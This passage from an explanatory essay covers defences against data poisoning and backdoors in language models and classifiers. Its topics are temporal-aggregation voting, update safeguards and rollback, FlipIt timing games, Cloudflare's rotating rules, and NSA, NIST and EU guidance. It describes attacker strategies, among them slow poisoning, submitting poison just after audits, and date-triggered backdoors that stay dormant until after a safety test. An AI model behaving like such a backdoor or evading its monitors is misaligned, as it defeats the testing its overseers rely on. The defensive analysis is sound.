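Their defence, temporal aggregation, trains a separate classifier on each period's data and lets the most recent ones vote. In one version, each of 24 classifiers was trained on a single month, so poison from the last eight months could affect at most eight of them. Suppose the other 16 vote 13 to three for travel over politics. Even if the attacker switches all eight recent votes to politics, travel still wins 13 to 11. If the older classifiers had split 11 to five, the attacker could have changed the result.

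The vote's guarantee for each headline therefore depends on how clearly the older classifiers agree. With 24 monthly classifiers, the vote protected a sizeable share of the headlines against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months before the end of data collection, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. Accuracy on clean data fell only slightly. The guarantee applies to any input, including one with a trigger, but the researchers measured it only on ordinary headlines.

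Giving each classifier more months of data weakens the defence against short attacks. If every classifier learns from 12 months, poison from a single month can affect 12 of them. Using more classifiers strengthens the defence, because an attacker has to keep poisoning the data for longer to control enough votes. Patient attackers can still win, because a slow attack like the one against the network detector would eventually reach every classifier.

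A developer who already retrains regularly needs little extra training, because each period adds one new classifier and the old ones stay in use. Running all of them can also take little compute if they share most of their parts, as Wang and Feizi's did. However, all 24 of those classifiers relied on the same pretrained RoBERTa, and the guarantee doesn't cover poison in RoBERTa's pretraining data. Monthly adapters on top of one large pretrained language model would have the same gap. To close it, a developer would have to pretrain many large models separately and find a way to combine their free-text outputs, which is much harder than counting votes for a category.

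A more practical benefit may be extra time for detection. Wang and Feizi suggest that if every attack takes months to succeed, defenders can examine more data before it does. If defenders can also trace and reverse each successful attack quickly, the attacker gains little from months of work.

### Safeguards for the update itself

Several precautions could make each retraining cycle safer. These studies didn't test them on backdoored language models, so the case for them is based mostly on how poisoning works.

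A developer can retrain a model every week and still delay the intake of new data, by using only pages that a crawler first saw at least 60 days ago. Every attack then has to start at least 60 days before the training it targets. The delay helps only if someone corrects or removes the poison in that time, as with the Wikipedia corrections that Carlini and colleagues proposed waiting for. The developer could crawl each page again after 60 days and discard text that the site has since removed, but this would miss poison that nobody had noticed.

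A delay also makes the model less current, which matters more for some subjects than others. When Wang and Feizi trained a classifier on the latest 12 months of data instead of just the latest month, its accuracy on world news fell from 59% to 26%, while its accuracy on travel rose from 52% to 62%. This test added older data and didn't remove the newest, so it is only a rough guide to how a delay would affect accuracy. Still, the developer of a cooking assistant could probably accept a long delay more easily than the developer of a news service.

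Developers can undo an update if their provenance records show when a crawler first fetched each document and which training runs used it. They can then find the last checkpoint from before a poisoned batch and identify the affected models. Records of which model generated each piece of synthetic data would help with the risk raised by Clarke and colleagues' results.

Before release, the developer should test the new version on examples that the update process can't change. For a classifier, these could be old attacks and ordinary requests that people have labelled by hand. The developer should check the results for each topic and format as well as the average, because a classifier could start blocking every question about one subject while its overall false-alarm rate barely moves. For an agent, the tests could include triggers from past attacks and inputs of different lengths. Passing has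 limited value, because the tests can't detect a trigger they don't include. Even under the tested conditions, an agent that takes no forbidden action in 300 independent tests could still take one about 1% of the time, since an agent with that rate would pass all 300 about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰).

Comparing the new version with the previous one can uncover changes that nobody thought to test for. The developer can give both versions the same prompts and investigate any differences in their answers or actions, or look for unusual changes in the weights. But if the previous version already has the backdoor, both will behave the same way. Slow poisoning is also hard to see this way. An effect that grows by 5% a week changes little between one version and the next, but after 20 weeks it is 2.65 times its original size. It therefore helps to compare every update with a fixed older version too.

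If an update turns out to be poisoned, rolling back to an earlier version is much faster than retraining. The model loses some recent knowledge and perhaps some security fixes, which the developer may have to restore separately. Rollback also requires a version from before the poison arrived. A developer who keeps only the last eight weekly versions and takes 120 days to discover a backdoor will find it in all eight. If the poison entered during pretraining, the developer has to go back to an earlier pretrained model, because every version built on the current one has learned from the same documents. The developer also has to remove the poisoned documents from the training data, or the next update could plant the backdoor again.

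## Should refreshes be fixed, random or prompted by events?

Developers should probably refresh a defence whenever something relevant changes, such as when someone discovers a trigger or new training data arrives, and by a set deadline even if nothing seems to have happened. Random timing helps mainly when an attacker could exploit a known date. No study appears to have compared these schedules on backdoored language models, so the arguments for each come from game theory, practice in other kinds of security, and official advice.

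### The case for fixed dates

A fixed schedule is easy to check and plan for. If a developer promises to review its rules on the first of every month, an auditor can ask for 12 dated reviews a year, and a manager can set aside staff and computing time for each one. A promise to refresh rules "when necessary" is much harder to enforce, because a developer that changed nothing all year may have found no reason to, or may have stopped looking.

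Refreshing on fixed dates also doesn't depend on anyone noticing an attack. Rules can go out of date while everything looks normal, and a dormant backdoor causes no visible problems, so a team that refreshes its defences only when something looks wrong might never refresh them.

A fixed schedule delays urgent fixes. With quarterly releases, a rule waits 45 days on average, but a developer can avoid most of that delay by allowing emergency releases. If nine out of ten discoveries led to an immediate release and the tenth waited for the next quarterly one, the average wait would be 4.5 days, close to the 3.5-day average of a weekly schedule.

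Emergency releases don't stop attackers from planning around a known date, such as that of a Wikipedia snapshot. Someone who supplies fine-tuning examples could wait until just after an audit to submit poisoned ones, and a backdoor with a date trigger could stay dormant until the day after an announced safety test.

### A game about secret takeovers

*FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) analyses how to time defences when nobody knows whether an attacker has already succeeded. It describes a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for one resource, such as a server or a password. Either player can take control at any time by making a move, but each move carries a penalty. Players can't see each other's moves, and they find out who held the resource only when they move themselves. Each player's score is the share of time they spent in control minus the penalties for their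 moves, averaged over time.

Suppose a defender resets a server every seven days, an attacker breaks in every 28 days, and neither knows when the other will move. One in four of the defender's weeks then contains a break-in. It is equally likely to come at any point in that week, so the attacker keeps control for half a week on average. That is 3.5 days out of 28, or 12.5%. When the defender moves at least as often as the attacker, the general formula is

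attacker's share of the time = *a*/(2*d*)

where *a* is the attacker's rate of moves and *d* is the defender's. If the defender is slower, the defender's own share is *d*/(2*a*). A defender who reset the server only every 90 days would control it about 16% of the time against the same attacker.

The 12.5% is an average over all possible starting days. Because 28 is a multiple of seven, every attack in this example falls the same number of days after a reset. An attacker who first struck one day after a reset would therefore hold the server for six days out of every 28, or 21% of the time. One who first struck a day before a reset would hold it for only 4% of the time. Van Dijk and colleagues suggest that the defender occasionally shift the whole schedule by a random amount, which would even out this luck.

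They also prove that if the attacker learns nothing about the timing, regular resets are better for the defender than resets with randomly drawn gaps and the same average rate. Uneven gaps help the attacker because a break-in at a random moment is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one. With a reset every seven days, a break-in would last 3.5 days on average. If the gaps alternated between one day and 13 days, the average gap would still be seven days, but a break-in would last about six days on average.

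### When the attacker knows the dates

An attacker who knows when resets happen can break in right after one and stay in control until the next. Attackers can learn the schedule even if the defender doesn't publish it. For example, someone with a stolen password can keep trying it and note when it stops working.

Random intervals make this kind of planning much harder. Van Dijk and colleagues study a defender who draws each interval from an exponential distribution, which makes a reset equally likely in any short period, however long ago the last one was. Knowing the time of the last reset then gives the attacker no help in predicting the next. They prove that the attacker's best response is to move at regular intervals, or to give up if attacking costs too much. If the defender makes *d* resets a day on average and the attacker moves every *t* days, then

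attacker's share of the time = (1 − e^(−*dt*))/(*dt*)

This table applies the formulas to a defender who resets the server once a week on average.

| Defender's resets | What the attacker knows | Share held with an attack every 28 days | Share held with an attack every 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly every 7 days | Nothing about the timing | 12.5% | 50% |
| Exactly every 7 days | The dates, and strikes just after a reset | 25% | Almost 100% |
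| At random, every 7 days on average | The time of the last reset, which doesn't help | 24.5% | 63% |

Random intervals prevent the worst result, but they nearly double the share held by a slow attacker who knew nothing about the dates. Against an attacker who can strike only every 28 days, they are hardly better than a fixed schedule that the attacker knows. Completely random timing is most useful against attackers who can return soon after every reset.

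Using less randomness could be a good compromise. For example, the defender could choose each gap between resets at random from four to ten days, with every length equally likely. An attacker who strikes every 28 days without knowing the timing would then hold the server for about 13.3% of the time, only slightly more than with fixed weekly resets. An attacker who knew when one reset happened would have little idea when the fourth reset after it would happen. An auditor could still check that no gap was longer than ten days.

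Van Dijk and colleagues simulated a related schedule in which the defender waits a fixed time after each reset, then a further random time. For the costs they tried, this schedule improved the defender's score by 15% to 140% compared with purely exponential intervals. The fixed wait let both players move less often, which saved the defender money.

Hiding the schedule helps less if the attacker can check for changes without penalty. Anyone can send a trigger to a public chatbot every hour and quickly notice when a new rule blocks it. In this part of the game, however, the attacker has to accept the penalty for a full move to learn when the defender last acted.

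### The cost of each move

A defender who resets a server often enough can make attacking it unprofitable. Suppose breaking in costs an attacker as much as ten days of control are worth. An attacker who knows the reset dates can hold the server for at most the whole gap between resets, so breaking in loses money if the gap is shorter than ten days. One who doesn't know the dates can hold it for half the gap on average at best, so breaking in loses money if the gap is shorter than 20 days. A defender whose resets are less than ten days apart could even publish the schedule.

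Much therefore depends on how easy a reset is. Van Dijk and colleagues recommend virtual machines, simulated computers that an organisation can quickly replace with a clean copy. For language models, adding a filter rule takes little effort, while retraining from scratch takes months. A developer could reasonably refresh rules often and reserve retraining for backdoors that rules can't contain.

The attacker's speed matters too. Someone looking for a wording that gets past an input filter can respond to a new rule within minutes, but someone who poisons web pages can't retake control the day after a rule refresh. They have to wait for a crawler to copy the pages and for the developer to train and deploy another model. Against this attacker, it is most useful to hide the dates on which the developer collects or audits training data.

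### When a reset doesn't restore control

In the basic game, every move succeeds completely. This suits password resets and encryption key replacement, two of the uses that Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues (2012) explore, because a new password shuts out whoever had the old one. Training on clean data is much less reliable because it often leaves a weakened backdoor behind.

If each weekly reset had an independent 50% chance of removing the attacker, the 28-day attacker's share would rise from 12.5% to about 35%. If the resets never worked on a particular backdoor, as when a blocklist doesn't include its trigger or payload, the attacker would stay in control after the first success, however often the resets came.

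Van Dijk and colleagues describe a version of the game with two kinds of repair, patching a computer and reinstalling its software. Only reinstalling removes an intruder who got in through an unknown flaw. For a language model, the closest equivalent to reinstalling is to go back to a version from before it was poisoned, or to retrain from scratch on data that no longer contains the poison.

The basic game also has only one resource, whereas real systems usually have several that an attacker can target (Laszka, Horvath and colleagues, 2014, *FlipThem*). A developer who cleans a model but leaves the poisoned dataset in place may have to clean the next model as well.

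An attacker can also do a lot of harm while in control for only a small share of the time. In the game, every day of control is worth the same, but an agent can send out a company's credentials in a few seconds. For that payload, the chance that the attacker gets any opportunity matters more than the average time in control.

### Cloudflare's random rules

Random timing can also stop attackers from learning how a defence works. On 31 August 2026, Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, launched a system for detecting bots, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare launches Adaptive Intelligence to rewrite bot rules on the fly* (2026). Bots are automated programs that do things like test stolen passwords. The company's announcement, Pope's *Introducing Adaptive Intelligence*, describes a plan for "disposable" rules that each target one attack. The system would introduce and retire them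 at random intervals.

Changing the rules repeatedly is meant to make trial and error less useful. A bot operator facing a fixed rule can change one detail at a time until a request gets through. If rules keep appearing and disappearing, the same request might fail in the morning and succeed in the afternoon, so the operator can't easily tell which change made the difference. The system could also recognise a bot without visibly reacting, which would give its operator even less to learn from.

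SiliconANGLE describes the rotating rules as if they were already running, but according to Pope, only continuous retraining was available at launch and the rules would follow soon. The announcement gives no detection rates or comparison with fixed rules, so it is evidence that a large security company finds the idea plausible, but not that random intervals work.

The part that did launch retrains a detection model on live traffic. Before a new version affects any visitors, Cloudflare runs it alongside the old one and compares their results. This should catch a version that blocks more real people. It may not catch a version that bot operators have gradually trained to accept their traffic, as happened with the network detector that learned to ignore attacks. The announcement does not discuss that risk.

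Retiring rules at random makes more sense for bots than for a known backdoor. Bot operators change their methods, so an old rule may soon be useless. The trigger in a deployed model stays the same, so removing the rule that blocks "purple umbrella" would reopen the exposure window until the rule was restored. Cloudflare plans to keep a record of past attacks so that it can rebuild a retired rule, but a backdoor could cause harm the first time it is used after the rule is removed. A developer could leave the rule in place and randomise other checks, such as which training examples people inspect and when.

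### Refreshing when something happens

Any information about the other side's moves helps a player in FlipIt, and van Dijk and colleagues advise defenders to monitor their systems to time their own moves better. They conjecture, but have not proved, that a defender who reacts to what each move reveals can do better against a well-informed attacker than one who doesn't.

Some useful triggers are signs of an attack, such as a payload in an agent's logs or a warning from another developer that a shared dataset is poisoned. These call for an immediate response.

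Other events come from the developer's own work, such as adding a dataset, fine-tuning the model or giving an agent access to email. The developer knows when these changes happen, so checking the defences at each one avoids some of the risk of waiting for an alarm that a dormant backdoor would not set off. The release of a better scanner is also a good reason to retest existing models.

Reacting quickly has its own risks. A rule written in an hour may block many legitimate requests, and a team that receives too many alerts may start ignoring them. Attackers can also create events on purpose. Huang, Chang and colleagues found that an attacker can poison the automatic updating of a safety classifier, so a system that turns every reported attack into a new rule gives outsiders some control over its rules. I would make emergency rules narrow and temporary, then replace them with properly tested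 ones.

Developers still need a deadline for refreshing defences, to deal with changes that nobody notices. They can set one by measuring how quickly a defence gets worse. Piet and colleagues' jailbreak detector, for example, missed 0.2% of attacks at first and 5.5% after nine months without updates. If the rate had risen steadily, a developer willing to miss 2% would have needed to update the detector after about three months. This method is harder to apply to backdoors, because developers rarely have new, real ones to test against.

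### What official guidance says about timing

*AI Data Security* (2025) ties most of its checks to events. The US National Security Agency wrote this guidance with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It recommends that organisations clean their training data regularly, especially before every training or fine-tuning run, and retest a model whenever new data or user feedback goes into it. If the database of training data fails its security check at the start of a run, the guidance recommends stopping the run and auditing the database.

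The guidance also recommends some regular checks but sets no fixed interval for them. The maintainers of a web dataset should periodically download its contents again to check for changes. Organisations should regularly check whether a model still performs as expected, at an interval that depends on the system and its use. For high-stakes uses such as healthcare, the NSA guidance favours continuous monitoring.

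Its advice on randomness is better supported by evidence. To protect snapshots of sites like Wikipedia, it recommends the two remedies that Carlini and colleagues proposed, copying pages in a random order and adding a review period, and it cites their estimate of how much an attacker could poison.

One part of the guidance could lead developers to refresh too late. According to the guidance, slow changes in a model's performance are more likely to come from ordinary changes in the data, and sudden ones from an attack. A developer who waited for a sudden drop in accuracy would miss both a slow attack, like the one on the network detector, and a dormant backdoor, though the rule may be fair for crude attacks.

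In June 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, published advice that goes further towards constant updating. It recommends that developers continually search for prompts that defeat their guardrails (the rules that restrict what a system will do), update the guardrails against each one they find, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding another successful prompt take more resources than attackers have, much like making the attacker in FlipIt give up.

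This advice draws on a mathematical argument by Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every harmful prompt. The argument adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that a fixed set of mathematical rules always leaves some true statements unproved. It runs roughly as follows:

1. There are infinitely many harmful prompts, because adding a harmless sentence to one produces another, longer one.
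2. Only finitely many computer programs have a length of *n* bits or less. For infinitely many harmful prompts, it is therefore true that every program that outputs the prompt is longer than *n* bits.
3. Suppose a checker could prove this for some prompt. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found one, and output that prompt.
4. The search program needs only about log₂ *n* bits, plus a fixed amount. For a large enough *n*, it is shorter than *n* bits, which contradicts what the checker proved.

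The checker therefore can't prove some true statements about harmful prompts. But those statements are about the length of the programs that can output a prompt, and a filter can block a prompt without proving anything about that length. A filter that blocked every prompt would stop all the harmful ones, although it would be useless. So I doubt that this argument alone shows that every useful filter can be beaten.

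The record of attackers repeatedly finding new ways around guardrails is better support for updating them. Vassilev cites the 2025 NIST taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues as evidence that the number of known attacks keeps growing. Vassilev is fairly cautious about what updates achieve, saying that prompts that beat the old rules may fail against the new ones. The taxonomy doesn't set a schedule for updates, and the proof, even if it were completely convincing, wouldn't show whether a developer should update daily or monthly. Both the proof and NIST's advice concern harmful prompts, and neither tests whether frequent updates shorten the life of a backdoor.

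Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers poisoning more directly. It requires high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, their security measures must include ways to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data and pretrained components. The article sets no maximum interval between checks.

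### What should prompt each refresh

None of this guidance gives a maximum interval in days or cites an experiment that could support one for backdoors. The prompts for a refresh in this table combine the official advice with what is known about how each defence fails. The last column gives an interval only where a measurement supports one.

| Defence | What should prompt a refresh | Longest interval with evidence behind it |
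|---|---|---|
| Training-data filter | Every training or fine-tuning run, or the discovery of new poison | None |
| Hashes and provenance records | Every download or change to the data, or a failed check | None |
| Blocklist | The discovery of a trigger, payload or poisoned source | None |
| Input classifier | A new kind of attack, or a rise in missed attacks or false alarms | Two months for jailbreaks with correct labels, in Piet and colleagues' test; none for backdoors |
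| Model scanner | A new model version or a new detection method | None |
| Probe on activations | Any change to the model's weights | None |
| Permissions and sandboxes | A new tool, task or connection | None |
| Retraining from scratch on a rescreened corpus | A backdoor that rules can't contain and clean training doesn't remove | None |
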